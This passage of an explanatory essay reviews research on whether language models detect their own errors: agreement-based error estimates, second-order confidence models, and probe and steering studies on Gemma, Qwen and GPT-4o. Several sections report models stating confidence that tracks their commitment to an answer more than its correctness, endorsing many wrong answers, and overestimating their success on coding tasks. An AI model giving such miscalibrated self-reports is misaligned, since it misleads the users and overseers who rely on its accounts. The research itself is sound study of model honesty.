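One pair gives one equation with two unknowns, which is not enough. But three classifiers form three pairs, and so give three equations with three unknowns. Call the classifiers A, B and C, and suppose that A and B agree on 74% of the questions, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. The values of $2a - 1$ are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the last leaves only A's factor:

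$$(1 - 2e_A)^2 = \frac{0.48 \times 0.32}{0.24} = 0.64.$$

If A is right more often than chance, $1 - 2e_A = 0.8$ and its error rate is 0.1. The other equations then give 0.2 for B and 0.3 for C.

We have to assume that the three classifiers beat chance, because error rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 would produce exactly the same agreement as 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. This is another pair of worlds that the observations can't distinguish without an assumption.

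Independence matters just as much, and is harder to defend. Suppose that on a fifth of the questions all three classifiers make the same mistake, perhaps because they learned from the same faulty source. On the remaining questions, their errors are independent, with the same rates as before. The agreement rates rise to about 79%, 73% and 70%, and the method now gives estimates that are far too low:

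| Classifier | Error rate on the remaining questions | True error rate overall | Estimate from agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.22 |

The three agreement rates would not reveal the problem, since three equations with three unknowns usually have a solution. A fourth classifier would help, because it would make six equations with only four unknowns. If the errors were independent, multiplying $2a - 1$ for A and B by $2a - 1$ for C and D would give the same result as multiplying $2a - 1$ for A and C by $2a - 1$ for B and D. A mismatch would show that some errors were related, but a match would not show that they were independent, because four copies of one classifier always agree and would pass the test with an estimated error rate of zero. DeepSeek's ten wrong counts of one letter suggest that repeated answers from a single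 language model are closer to copies than to independent classifiers.

Neural networks that learned from the same data are also far from independent, but in some experiments their disagreement has predicted their accuracy well. In 2022, Yiding Jiang and colleagues trained pairs of image classifiers on the same pictures, changing only the random choices in training. On new, unlabelled pictures, two networks disagreed about as often as each was wrong. They proved that the disagreement and error rates are equal on average if the collection of such networks is calibrated, meaning roughly that an answer given by 80% of the networks is right 80% of the time.

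Suppose, for example, that 80% of the networks answer "cat" to a certain kind of question and 20% answer "dog". Two networks picked at random disagree with probability $2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.32$. If "cat" is right for 80% of these questions and "dog" for the rest, a random network is wrong with probability $0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.8$, which is also 0.32. But if "cat" is right for only 50% of them, the error rate is 0.5, while the disagreement is still 0.32. The proof therefore assumes calibration instead of independent errors, and calibration is also what differed between the two worlds.

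Andreas Kirsch and Yarin Gal repeated the work in 2022 and found that the calibration of such a collection can get worse as disagreement increases. The estimate is then least reliable when the networks perform poorly, which is when a user would most want it. In the same year, Christina Baek and colleagues proposed a method for data that differ from the training data. They found that when many networks' accuracy on familiar data has a linear relationship with their accuracy on unfamiliar data, their agreement with each other follows nearly the same line. One can then fit the line to agreement, which needs no labels, and use it to predict accuracy on the unfamiliar data. The prediction still requires labels for the familiar data, and it relies on an observed regularity that could fail on the next dataset. Kirsch and Gal note a similar limit for the simpler method, since checking whether a collection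 of networks is calibrated on new data requires labels for that data.

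## How a second evaluation makes error detection possible

Disagreements among classifiers carry information about their error rates only if their mistakes are partly independent. Similarly, when a single system judges its own answer, the signal that checks the answer has to be partly independent of the signal that chose it. People seem to meet this condition often. *Metacognition in human decision-making* (Yeung and Summerfield, 2012) reviews evidence that people are often aware of their mistakes without feedback, and that their confidence in a decision correlates with how well they did.

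Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, model error detection mathematically. They distinguish between first-order confidence, which a system computes from the same signal that selected the answer, and second-order confidence, which it computes through a partly independent evaluation after choosing the answer.

### A choice and a check

Suppose an observer has to say whether a cloud of dots is drifting up ($d = 1$) or down ($d = -1$), and both are equally likely. She receives a noisy signal $x$, which follows a normal distribution with mean $d$ and standard deviation 1. She answers "up" if $x$ is positive and "down" otherwise. She is correct 84% of the time.

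If she also reads her confidence from $x$, Bayes' theorem gives

$$P(d = 1 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2x}}.$$

She answers "up" only when $x$ is positive, and this probability is then always above 0.5. The same holds for "down". She is unsure when $x$ is near zero, but $x$ never favours the answer she didn't give.

In the second-order model, she checks her answer with another signal, $y$. Suppose $y$ has the same mean and standard deviation as $x$ but independent noise. She has answered "up", and $y$ turns out to be −1.5. The checking process has no access to $x$ itself, only to the answer that $x$ produced. It can therefore use two pieces of evidence:

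1. A checking signal of −1.5 is $e^{2y} = e^{-3}$, or about 0.05, times as likely if the dots are drifting up as if they are drifting down.
2. She answers "up" on 84% of upward trials and 16% of downward trials, so her answer is 5.3 times as likely if the dots are drifting up.

Multiplying these gives odds of about 0.26 to 1 that she was correct, which is a confidence of 0.26/1.26, or about 0.21. She should conclude that she probably made an error.

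Her confidence would have been only 0.05 based on $y$ alone. Her own answer raises her confidence because it carries some information about $x$. If $y$ had been exactly zero, her confidence would have been 0.84, her usual accuracy.

With these numbers, she rejects the answer "up" whenever $y$ is below about −0.83. She then rejects 57% of her wrong answers and 3% of her correct ones. If she reversed every answer she rejected, her accuracy would rise from 84% to 90%.

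The calculation depends on how reliable she thinks her answers are. If she wrongly believed that 98% of them were correct, the same $y$ of −1.5 would leave her 71% confident in "up", and she would keep that answer. She could not tell from a single pair of signals that her belief was mistaken. Fleming and Daw show in simulations that mistaken beliefs about one's own signals can produce several patterns of overconfidence and underconfidence.

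### What happens as the signals become more alike

In one person's brain, the two signals probably share some noise. The more they share, the fewer errors she can catch. The table applies the model to the same observer, assuming that she knows the correlation between $x$ and $y$ and allows for it.

| Correlation between the signals | Wrong answers she rejects |
|---|---|
| 0 | 57% |
| 0.5 | 34% |
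| 0.8 | 19% |
| 0.95 | 9% |
| 1 | 0% |

Correlation between the two signals mostly makes disagreement rarer, and hardly changes how strongly a given disagreement indicates an error. At a correlation of 0.8, an answer of "up" with a $y$ of −1.5 still gives a confidence of about 0.20. But $y$ falls that low on only about 0.5% of her wrong answers, compared with 31% when the signals are independent. At a correlation of 1, $x$ and $y$ are the same signal and the model becomes first-order.

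The same calculation works for somebody else's answer. Fleming and Daw introduce the model with two people, one who answers and one who rates the answer. The rater's signal would usually be less correlated with another person's choice than with her own, so she would catch more of the other person's mistakes than of her own, even if both people were equally accurate. The calculation doesn't require her to represent an answer as her own.

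### A second view or more time

A rival explanation of how people notice errors is that the observer might keep receiving evidence after she answers and add it to what she already had. If $x$ was 0.4 and the later evidence is −1.9, the total is −1.5, and her confidence in "up" falls to 0.05. Fleming and Daw call this a postdecisional model. In their review, Yeung and Summerfield favour an account of this kind, in which the systems that made the decision keep processing it afterwards.

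Both models allow error detection, but people learn from their own answers only in the second-order model. In the postdecisional model, the total already includes $x$, so the answer adds nothing. Fleming and Daw used the second-order model to predict that people who answer before rating their confidence would separate their right answers from their wrong ones better than people who rate first, and would be less confident overall. In an anagram experiment by Siedlecka and colleagues, answering first improved the separation, but the drop in confidence was not statistically significant. *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* reports two further experiments in which people evaluated themselves better when they could use information about their own action, though their confidence was lower in only one. These results suggest that people treat their own answers as evidence.

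A trivia question, unlike the dots, has many possible answers. If the most probable of 365 birthdays has a probability of only 2%, a first-order system can correctly judge that this answer is probably wrong, but it cannot judge that another date is more likely. So a language model can express doubt about its answer without having a second signal. To show that it has one, researchers have to find out whether its doubts depend on something besides the probabilities that produced the answer.

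### How Gemma computes its stated confidence

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (March 2026), Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues studied where a model's stated confidence comes from. They showed Gemma 3 27B a trivia question and its own earlier answer, followed by a line break and instructions to choose one of ten confidence classes. The hidden state at the line break cannot depend on the request for a rating because the request comes later. If Gemma worked out its confidence only when asked, this state should contain nothing that directly controls the rating.

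The researchers tested this by steering. They averaged the hidden states for 25 answers that Gemma had rated "Almost certain", did the same for 25 it had rated "No chance", and subtracted the second average from the first. All fifty answers were correct, so the vector reflected Gemma's confidence in its answers rather than whether they were correct. Adding the vector at the line break raised Gemma's stated confidence and subtracting it lowered that confidence, most strongly at layers 21 to 25. At the last position of the prompt, where Gemma produces the rating, the effect peaked later, at layers 30 to 35. Steering at the position just after the line break had no effect.

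The researchers copied the line-break state from one question into the run for a different question, to rule out the possibility that the line break held only information about the answer, from which later positions could compute a confidence. Gemma's confidence rating fell when a high-confidence answer received the state from a low-confidence one, and rose when the swap was reversed. Swaps between answers with equal confidence controlled for the disruption that any foreign state would cause.

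The researchers also traced how information reaches the rating by blocking connections between positions. When they stopped the final position from reading the question and answer directly, the first token of the rating changed in about 10% of cases, no more than in a control. With a short prompt, stopping the final position from reading the line break changed that token in about 21% of cases. This had no effect with the original prompt, perhaps because the more than one hundred tokens in between could carry the information forward.

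Finally, the researchers compared stated confidence with the token log-probabilities. Six summaries of the log-probabilities, including their mean and minimum, together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence. The hidden state at the line break explained a further 38%. Intervening at the position that produces the first token of the answer did not change the rating. Stated confidence therefore seems to come mostly from an evaluation made after the answer is complete.

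Kumaran and colleagues regard this storage at the line break as the main pathway but not the only one. When they scrambled the answer and restored only the line-break state, they recovered 24% of the lost confidence, which leaves room for other pathways. The swap and restoration results also held in Magistral Small, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. But removing its line-break state had no effect, probably because the written reasoning held the same information. In all these experiments, the model was rereading an earlier answer of its own. The results show that it evaluates an answer without waiting to be asked, but they are less direct evidence that it does so while first writing the answer.

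### Predicting which answers Gemma rejects

A model can store a confidence signal that doesn't help it detect errors. In the April study, Kumaran and colleagues tested whether Gemma's signal helps, using the verification experiment in which Gemma judged its own trivia answers Y or N.

Gemma endorsed 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones, so its verdicts were correct about 82% of the time. This is only slightly better than the 75.5% it would have scored by always answering Y. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* makes the same point about a model that is right on 80% of questions and always claims to be right. Gemma's $d'$ of 1.67 is more informative, because always answering Y would give a $d'$ of zero.

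The researchers then asked what predicts these verdicts. If Gemma's verdicts came from the same signal that determined its answers, the log-probabilities should predict the verdicts well. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing the answers Gemma endorsed from those it rejected.

| Predictor of the verdict | All answers | Wrong answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Token log-probability | 0.67 | 0.53 |
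| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Best combination without the probe | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the line break | 0.99 | 0.96 |

The column for wrong answers is more useful, because the best combination for all answers includes whether the answer was right, which the researchers knew and Gemma did not. Among wrong answers, log-probabilities hardly predict which ones Gemma will reject, while stated confidence predicts this moderately well. A classifier that used only surface features such as word choice and length scored 0.56 on the verdicts, so those features did not explain the probe's success.

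This counts against a purely first-order account of the verdicts. However, the log-probabilities were slightly better than stated confidence at predicting whether an answer was right. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) warns that which signal looks better can depend on how researchers measure them, even for the same answers.

This result also does not favour the second-order model over the postdecisional one. A model that kept processing the question after answering would also have information that the log-probabilities lacked. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to hold the evidence fixed and test whether choosing an answer changes the model's confidence. Kumaran and colleagues prefer a comparison with human memory. Someone who cannot recall the capital of Australia may say "Sydney" and then recognise that this is wrong. Similarly, reading the completed answer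 could let a language model use facts about Sydney that it had not used when it started from the question. This is plausible, but the experiments do not test which facts the model uses.

### Removing and restoring the signal

In the patching experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, restoring only the line-break state recovered about 74% of the sensitivity Gemma had lost ($d'$ rose from 0.09 to 0.89, compared with 1.17 without any intervention). The line-break state therefore holds enough information to support most of Gemma's error detection.

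But Gemma does not need the line-break state. When the researchers replaced only that state with an average and left the answer intact, $d'$ changed by no more than 0.06 at any layer. The last token of the answer seems to carry the same information. Removing that token's state at layer 27 left $d'$ at 0.82, and removing both states left it at 0.31.

These two results fit together if the model keeps the evaluation in more than one place. The last answer token is harder to interpret because it also contains part of the answer. Removing its state may destroy the evaluation or the part of the answer that later layers need to evaluate. The line break contains none of the answer's text, but its state can hold information about the answer, so restoring it might also let later layers evaluate the answer afresh. The swap experiment from March makes this less likely for stated confidence. The April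 study reports no such swap for verdicts.

The main results also held in Qwen 2.5 7B, a smaller model from Alibaba. It got 58.5% of 3,500 trivia questions right, endorsed 95% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones, and had a $d'$ of 1.63. Restoring its line-break state recovered about 70% of the ability it lost when the researchers scrambled the answer. As before, removing only that state made no difference.

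Qwen differed from Gemma in two ways. First, log-probabilities (AUROC 0.75) predicted the verdict better than stated confidence (0.70) across all its answers, although stated confidence was better among the wrong answers. Second, scrambling the answer lowered Qwen's $d'$ only from 1.44 to 0.83. Without a usable answer to evaluate, the model could still partly distinguish its wrong answers from its right ones, probably from the difficulty of the question. Much of what looks like error detection in Qwen may therefore be a general expectation of failure on hard questions, with no evaluation of the particular answer.

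### Which revisions succeed

When the observer of the dots detects an error, they also know the right answer, because only one other answer is available. A trivia question has many possible answers, so detecting an error doesn't reveal the right one. Gemma changed 856 of its 1,764 wrong answers, and only about a third of those changes produced a right answer. Revising still raised Gemma's overall accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and Qwen's by 4.7.

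Kumaran and colleagues tested whether anything predicted which of these 856 changes would succeed. Stated confidence (AUROC 0.52), the strength of the verdict (0.53) and a combination of the available signals (0.48) were all close to chance. A probe at the line break scored 0.61.

With this many cases, the result is probably not due to chance. The researchers conclude that the model encodes whether it has the knowledge to fix an error, and suggest that developers could monitor the line break and ask for a revision only when one is likely to help. An AUROC of 0.61 gives weak support for that use. A developer who relied on this signal would often request revisions that failed and skip revisions that would have worked.

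Across all of Qwen's wrong answers, the probe predicted success with an AUROC of 0.77. The main text compares this with a baseline of 0.57, but the detailed results give 0.72 for the combination of other signals, so the probe's advantage over that combination is small. Among the wrong answers that Qwen changed, the probe's AUROC was 0.68, compared with 0.58.

Probes did better when Gemma had to replace wrong answers that another model had written. They predicted success with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.86, and the strength of the verdict also had some predictive value, at 0.66 to 0.71. But Gemma had answered most of these questions correctly on its first attempt, so in many cases the probes may only have been detecting whether Gemma already knew the answer.

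The researchers repeated the experiment on MNLI, a test in which the model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. They analysed only the neutral cases, where Gemma's verdicts varied enough to study. Gemma was much worse at detecting its errors in these cases ($d'$ = 0.53). Among the answers it endorsed, its average confidence was higher for the wrong ones (0.61) than for the right ones (0.57). A line-break probe still predicted Gemma's verdicts (AUROC 0.87) and whether its revisions would succeed (AUROC 0.86).

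A probe trained on the MNLI verdicts predicted the trivia verdicts well, scoring 0.93, but one trained on trivia scored only 0.59 on MNLI. The probes for successful revisions did not transfer in either direction. Any general signal that an answer is wrong therefore does not seem to come with a general signal that the model can correct it.

### Errors that pass both evaluations

The highest numbers in the April study are for predicting Gemma's verdict on its answer, not whether the answer is right. The probe's score correlated at 0.91 with the strength of the verdict, but at only 0.46 with the correctness of the answer. A probe that reproduced every Y and N exactly would also reproduce every mistaken Y. Given Gemma's endorsement rates, it would separate right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of (1 + 0.98 − 0.68)/2, or 0.65, which is lower than the 0.76 from the log-probabilities.

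Kumaran and colleagues show with verdict probes that the line-break state contains more information about the model's coming verdict than its stated confidence does. They write that the state contains more information about the model's accuracy, but the probes do not establish this, because a verdict may reflect the model's commitment to an answer more than whether the answer is true.

Gemma's readiness to reject another model's answers is also hard to interpret. It endorsed 31% of the other model's most plausible wrong answers, but 59% of its own wrong answers to the same set of questions. One possible explanation, from Fleming and Daw's model, is that a checking signal is less correlated with somebody else's choice. But the gap could also reflect question difficulty. Gemma's own errors all come from questions it got wrong, while many of the other model's wrong answers are to questions Gemma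 could answer correctly. Gemma would reject more of the wrong answers to those easier questions even if its checking signal worked the same way for both models' answers.

The more serious limit is that both of Gemma's evaluations draw on what it learned in training. In the example of the dots, the two signals had separate noise but were both centred on the true direction. Suppose instead that on a tenth of the trials the observer unknowingly sees the dots in a mirror that swaps up and down. On those trials, both signals are centred on the wrong direction. She still rejects 57% of the errors that come from noise, but only 3% of those that come from the mirror. Her accuracy falls to 77% while her average confidence stays at 84%. When noise gives her the correct answer on a mirror trial, she rejects it 57% of the time.

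If a false date appears repeatedly in the training text, a language model could produce it easily and also judge it correct on rereading. A second evaluation can help if the model has learned the right date but failed to produce it, but it shouldn't be expected to help if the model has learned the wrong date. Gemma endorsed about 1,200 wrong answers. It may have endorsed some because it had learned false information and others because its check was too noisy or too lenient, and Kumaran and colleagues do not separate these causes. Researchers could test this by having Gemma judge both wrong answers that it gives every time it answers a question and wrong answers that it gives only occasionally. If false information is the main cause, Gemma should endorse the consistent errors much more often.

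## What hidden states and stated confidence reveal about correctness

Gemma's hidden states predicted almost perfectly whether it would judge an answer correct, but it judged most of its wrong answers to be correct. To report its own errors, a model needs a signal that tracks whether its answers are right, and that signal has to affect what the model says or does. The signal may be weak, or it may be strong but not affect the report.

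### Early probes for correctness

In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to estimate, from a question alone, how likely they were to answer it correctly. They sampled many answers to each trivia question, checked them against the known answer, and trained an extra output on the share that were right. The estimates separated the questions a model could answer from those it could not, and partly did so on other kinds of task, though they were poorly calibrated there. The estimates also rose when the prompt included a document containing the answer, so they depended on more than how hard the question sounded.

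In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell recorded a model's hidden states while it read true and false statements about subjects such as cities, animals and chemical elements. They then trained a small classifier to tell true statements from false ones using those hidden states. On subjects absent from its training data, the classifier was right 71% to 83% of the time on average, depending on the model. But the researchers had compiled most of the statements themselves, so the result mainly concerned false sentences in general, not the model's own mistakes. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann later found that such classifiers failed on simple negations, probably because they had learned, at least in part, features that merely correlated with truth in the training statements.

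In 2024, Hadas Orgad and colleagues studied models' own answers and found the most information about correctness at the tokens that state the answer, such as the date in a sentence about a birthday. Their probes predicted errors well on new questions from the same dataset but often transferred poorly to other datasets. In some cases, a probe could pick out the right answer from a set of samples even though the model usually gave a wrong one.

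### Reasoning models and unfamiliar questions

Most of this work used models that answer straight away. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested two open models that reason in writing before answering, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B. They took 1,000 questions from each of four factual benchmarks and sampled ten responses per question, each ending with a confidence score from 1 to 100. They trained a linear probe on responses to 10,000 other questions from TriviaQA, one of the four benchmarks. The probe used the hidden state between the written reasoning and the final answer. The table gives the results for Qwen.

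| Benchmark | Answers right | ECE of stated confidence | ECE of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 73% | 0.178 | 0.015 |
| EntityQuestions | 27% | 0.529 | 0.014 |
| NQ-open | 44% | 0.436 | 0.078 |
| SimpleQA | 7% | 0.661 | 0.075 |

On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, Qwen answered 7% of the questions correctly, but its stated confidence averaged around 70%. The probe's scores stayed close to Qwen's accuracy on all four benchmarks, although the probe was trained on only one of them.

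The probe also separated correct from incorrect answers better than stated confidence did. For Qwen, its AUROC was 0.91 on EntityQuestions and 0.83 on NQ-open, compared with 0.81 and 0.71 for stated confidence. It did less well on SimpleQA, where its AUROC for Ministral was 0.63. On MATH-500, a set of math problems, the probe still ranked answers usefully, but its probabilities no longer matched the model's accuracy. The signal therefore transfers better than the earlier studies suggested, at least among factual questions with short answers.

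An AUROC over all responses can be high because the probe separates easy questions from hard ones. Xi and colleagues therefore also compared responses to the same question, using only questions that the model had answered sometimes correctly and sometimes incorrectly. The AUROC fell to 0.65 for Qwen and 0.64 for Ministral, no better than a score based on how often the model gave each answer. Using the probe to choose among a model's sampled answers worked about as well as taking the most common answer.

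So the probe mostly detects which questions the model can answer, and is much less able to detect whether a particular answer is wrong. A developer could use it to warn people against asking certain types of question. It would be much less useful to a model that had written both "3 July" and the correct date and had to choose between them.

### How a familiar name leads to a confident error

Some models have an internal signal for whether they can recall facts about a person or thing, and it affects whether they answer. In 2024, Javier Ferrando and colleagues found such signals in Gemma 2 using sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state down into a small number of active features, many of them interpretable. Some features became active when the input named a film, city, song or athlete that the model could recall facts about, and others when it could not recall any. Strengthening an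 "unknown" feature made the model decline to answer questions about familiar names, while strengthening a "known" feature made it invent facts about unfamiliar ones.

In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku:

1. When a user asks the model a question, features that lead to declining are active by default.
2. A familiar name activates features for known entities.
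3. These suppress the features for declining, and the model answers.
4. An unfamiliar name leaves the features for declining active, and the model says that it does not know.

The mechanism fails when the model recognises a name but lacks the fact the question asks for. The researchers asked Haiku to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, or to say "I don't know" if it was unsure. It named a famous paper on image recognition that Karpathy did not write. Karpathy's name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal, and other parts of the network then produced a plausible title.

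Familiarity with a name is a reasonable guide to knowledge, because a model that has seen a name often has usually learned something about the person. But a name can appear in the training text far more often than any one fact about the person. Adam Kalai's name is on many research papers, while his birthday may appear only once or not at all. Nobody has traced how DeepSeek produced its three dates, but a mechanism like Haiku's would give a date when the name is familiar and the birthday is not. Recognizing the name could therefore help cause the error, which a signal for whether the model knows the birthday would prevent.

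### Who detects the error

Many classifiers can be built from a hidden state with thousands of numbers, so researchers need graded answers to select the one that separates right answers from wrong ones. When this probe flags an error, it uses information from the model, but the researchers had to establish what that information indicates. Similarly, a doctor may find signs of infection in a patient's blood even when the patient feels well.

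Collin Burns and colleagues tried to do without the labels in 2022. They turned each question into two contradictory statements and looked for a direction in the hidden states that assigned them probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ adding up to 1. Their method minimises

$$(p^+ + p^- - 1)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2,$$

where the second term rules out giving every statement a probability of one half. The directions they found often separated true statements from false ones. But the expression has the same value if true and false change places, just as error rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 fitted the agreement of three classifiers as well as 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 did. Somebody still has to say which end of the direction means "true". Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues also showed in 2023 that many features besides truth meet the condition equally well. When they added a fictional character's opinions to the prompts,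 the method sometimes found the character's opinion instead of the truth.

Labels only help people find a signal, so a model could still use a signal found this way. Steering or patching can test whether it does, but the effect has to be selective. Removing a signal that the model uses to detect errors should make it worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. If the model only becomes more hesitant about every answer, its bias has changed. Experiments that restored Gemma's line-break state showed a selective effect of this kind on its verdicts. Experiments on familiar names show that models use familiarity, which only sometimes coincides with correctness.

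### Using confidence to decide whether to answer

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (March 2026), Kumaran, Daw and colleagues tested whether models act on their confidence when they can decline to answer. They turned SimpleQA into a multiple-choice test with four options. GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B and models from DeepSeek and Alibaba first answered 1,000 questions with no way to abstain. The researchers recorded the probability each model gave its chosen option, calibrated by temperature scaling on separate questions. In another prompt, they asked the model to rate its confidence. Then they asked the same questions again with a fifth option for abstaining.

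GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions. The probability it had assigned to its earlier answer predicted these abstentions much better than the question's difficulty or wording, or how easily a search could find relevant text. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when this probability was about 77%.

However, abstaining removed few errors relative to the number of correct answers it lost. GPT-4o's accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 63.7% to 69.1%. It answered 30% of all the questions correctly, compared with about 27.6% if it had skipped the same number at random. So GPT-4o acted on its confidence, but its confidence only weakly predicted its errors.

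To get causal evidence, the researchers steered Gemma using a vector derived from 50 questions it had answered correctly. On 25 of them, the probability of Gemma's best answer was well above that of abstaining, and on the other 25 the two were close. The vector was the difference between the average hidden states for the two groups. As the researchers moved from subtracting a large multiple of the vector to adding a large multiple, Gemma's abstention rate on new questions fell from 66.5% to 7%, while its accuracy on the questions it answered fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%.

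Kumaran and colleagues estimate that 67% of this effect came from a shift in confidence from the abstention option to the answer options. This figure is hard to interpret because Gemma used greedy decoding, so it abstained exactly when the abstention option had the highest probability. The shift in confidence is therefore largely a finer-grained measure of the decision itself. The vector also came from contrasting strong and weak preferences for answering over abstaining. The experiment clearly shows that a direction in Gemma's hidden states controls whether it answers, but it is weaker evidence that this direction represents the probability that the answer is correct.

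In the last phase, the researchers told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a threshold that varied from 0 to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, and its earlier confidence still predicted which questions it would answer. But it didn't apply the threshold literally. On questions where its confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time even when told to answer if it was more than 46% confident. Whether Gemma followed the threshold depended partly on how the instructions were worded. With the same instructions as GPT-4o, it hardly abstained until the threshold reached 80%, so the researchers generated twenty paraphrases. With 13 of them, Gemma abstained on more than 80% of the questions at a threshold of 100%, and the researchers used the one with the highest rate.

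Stated confidence also helped to predict abstention in all four models, even after the researchers controlled for the option probabilities, but it separated right answers from wrong ones less well than those probabilities did. A probe on Gemma's hidden states at the last token before the answer predicted both stated confidence and the option probabilities fairly well, but it predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59. Probing revealed no further information about correctness that helped to predict abstention. Gemma's decision to abstain thus depended on something in its stated confidence that was not evidence about whether it was right.

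### Stated confidence as a sign of commitment

In June, Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, studied this discrepancy directly. The experiment had two phases:

1. The model answered a question. In a separate prompt, it saw the question and its answer and rated how likely the answer was to be correct. Neither prompt mentioned abstaining.
2. In a new prompt, the model saw the question and its answer again. It chose either to give this answer to a user or to abstain. The prompt warned that some questions had no correct option and that it was "better to be safe than sorry".

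The rating can therefore be tested against two outcomes for the same answers, whether the answer was right and whether the model later stood by it. Kumaran subtracts one AUROC from the other:

$$\Delta = \text{AUROC}_{\text{abstention}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}.$$

A positive value means that the signal predicts the model's decision better than it predicts the truth.

Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B each answered two sets of questions without written reasoning. One was the multiple-choice SimpleQA, and the other was a set of science and engineering questions from MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question. In all eight combinations of model and benchmark, the models abstained more often after wrong answers than after right ones, by 3 to 22 percentage points. The table compares two forms of stated confidence with the calibrated probability of the chosen option.

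| Signal | AUROC for correctness | Median gap $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, ten classes | 0.53–0.65 | +0.13 |
| Stated confidence, 0 to 100 | 0.51–0.68 | +0.20 |
| Calibrated log-probability | 0.62–0.80 | +0.02 |

The second median excludes Gemma 4's numerical ratings on MMLU-Pro because more than 98% of them were 100. The pattern also held with a neutral prompt that left out the warning.

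A positive gap can arise even when stated confidence measures only the probability of being correct. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model rates 50 answers at 0.9 and 50 at 0.6, and abstains on those rated 0.6. Its ratings predict abstention with an AUROC of 1 but correctness with an AUROC of only 0.70, because 5 of the answers rated 0.9 are wrong and 30 of those rated 0.6 are right. The gap is 0.30, larger than any that Kumaran found for the ten-class ratings in these eight combinations.

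Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that the log-probabilities could predict. For the ten-class ratings, the remainder still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49, about chance). The log-probabilities still predicted both correctness (0.69) and abstention (0.63) after the part they shared with stated confidence was removed.

Kumaran concludes that stated confidence includes a separate component, a readiness to commit to the answer. His test assumes that if stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, the noise would affect the rating but not the later decision. But the model gets nearly the same prompt both times, so something in the question that makes a wrong answer look safe could raise the rating and also lead the model to stand by the answer. Such noise would predict commitment but not correctness, as the leftover confidence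 does, so it could also explain his result. In several combinations, higher leftover confidence went with more errors, which random noise would not explain, though the average of 0.47 was close to chance.

On either explanation, what stated confidence adds to the log-probabilities helps predict the model's behaviour but is almost no help in predicting whether the answer is right. This makes stated confidence less useful as an error report. The model's rating and its decision to answer could come from the same mistaken evaluation, so a user can't conclude that the ratings are accurate just because the model declines the questions it rates low and stands by those it rates high. The size of the problem depends on the task, since Gemma 3's stated confidence did nearly as well as its log-probabilities on the open trivia questions in the April study.

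The gap also appeared in models that reason before they answer. Kumaran tested Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 Think, GPT-oss-120B and Qwen 3 235B in its reasoning mode. He added difficult questions from SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam to the first two benchmarks. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of expert questions, which the models answered in their own words. The gap for stated confidence was positive in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, with a median of 0.16. Log-probabilities were available for seven combinations and had a median gap of −0.03. But they were no longer clearly better at separating right answers from wrong ones, and stated confidence did this better in four of the seven. A reasoning model has often settled on one option by the time it writes its answer, so the probability of that option no longer reflects uncertainty earlier in its reasoning.

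Gemma 4's hidden states matched its behaviour. Just after the answer, before any mention of abstaining, a probe predicted with an AUROC of 0.94 whether the model would later abstain. A probe for correctness at the same position reached 0.66. The two probes' directions were almost exactly perpendicular. At the end of the question, before the model had seen the options, the AUROCs were 0.68 for abstention and 0.53 for correctness, so most of the information about whether the model would abstain appeared after that point.

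Kumaran also steered Gemma 4 along a direction associated with stated confidence, after removing the part it shared with the log-probabilities. Steering towards low confidence made the model abstain more, so this direction passes the test for use. But the direction mostly reflects the model's disposition to stand by its answer.

### Forecasting success before starting

A model that represents where it tends to go wrong should be able to predict failure before attempting a task. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested this in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* They asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families for the probability that they would solve each of 1,140 Python tasks, and separately had them attempt the tasks. They turned off hidden reasoning so that a model couldn't solve the task before giving its forecast.

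All the models overestimated their success rate, though most did better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. More capable models were not generally better at this. Only the Claude family improved steadily, becoming less overconfident and better at predicting their successes.

In a further experiment, the researchers offered each model nine contracts in a row. The model could decline a contract, or accept it and gain a dollar for solving the task or lose a dollar for failing. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them. Accepting every contract or declining at random would earn nothing on average, while a perfect forecaster would earn 50 cents per contract offered. If the model's probability of success is $p$, accepting earns an average of $p - (1 - p) = 2p - 1$ dollars, so the model should accept when $p$ is above one half, unless it is risk-averse.

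Each model could see its earlier attempts and how they had turned out. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts and roughly broke even. Claude Sonnet 3.5 reduced its acceptance rate to about half by the fifth contract and began to make money. It did so by becoming more cautious, which let it use its existing ability to recognise which tasks it would fail. That ability, measured by AUROC, did not improve. Even after repeated failures, all the models still predicted success more than half the time on average.

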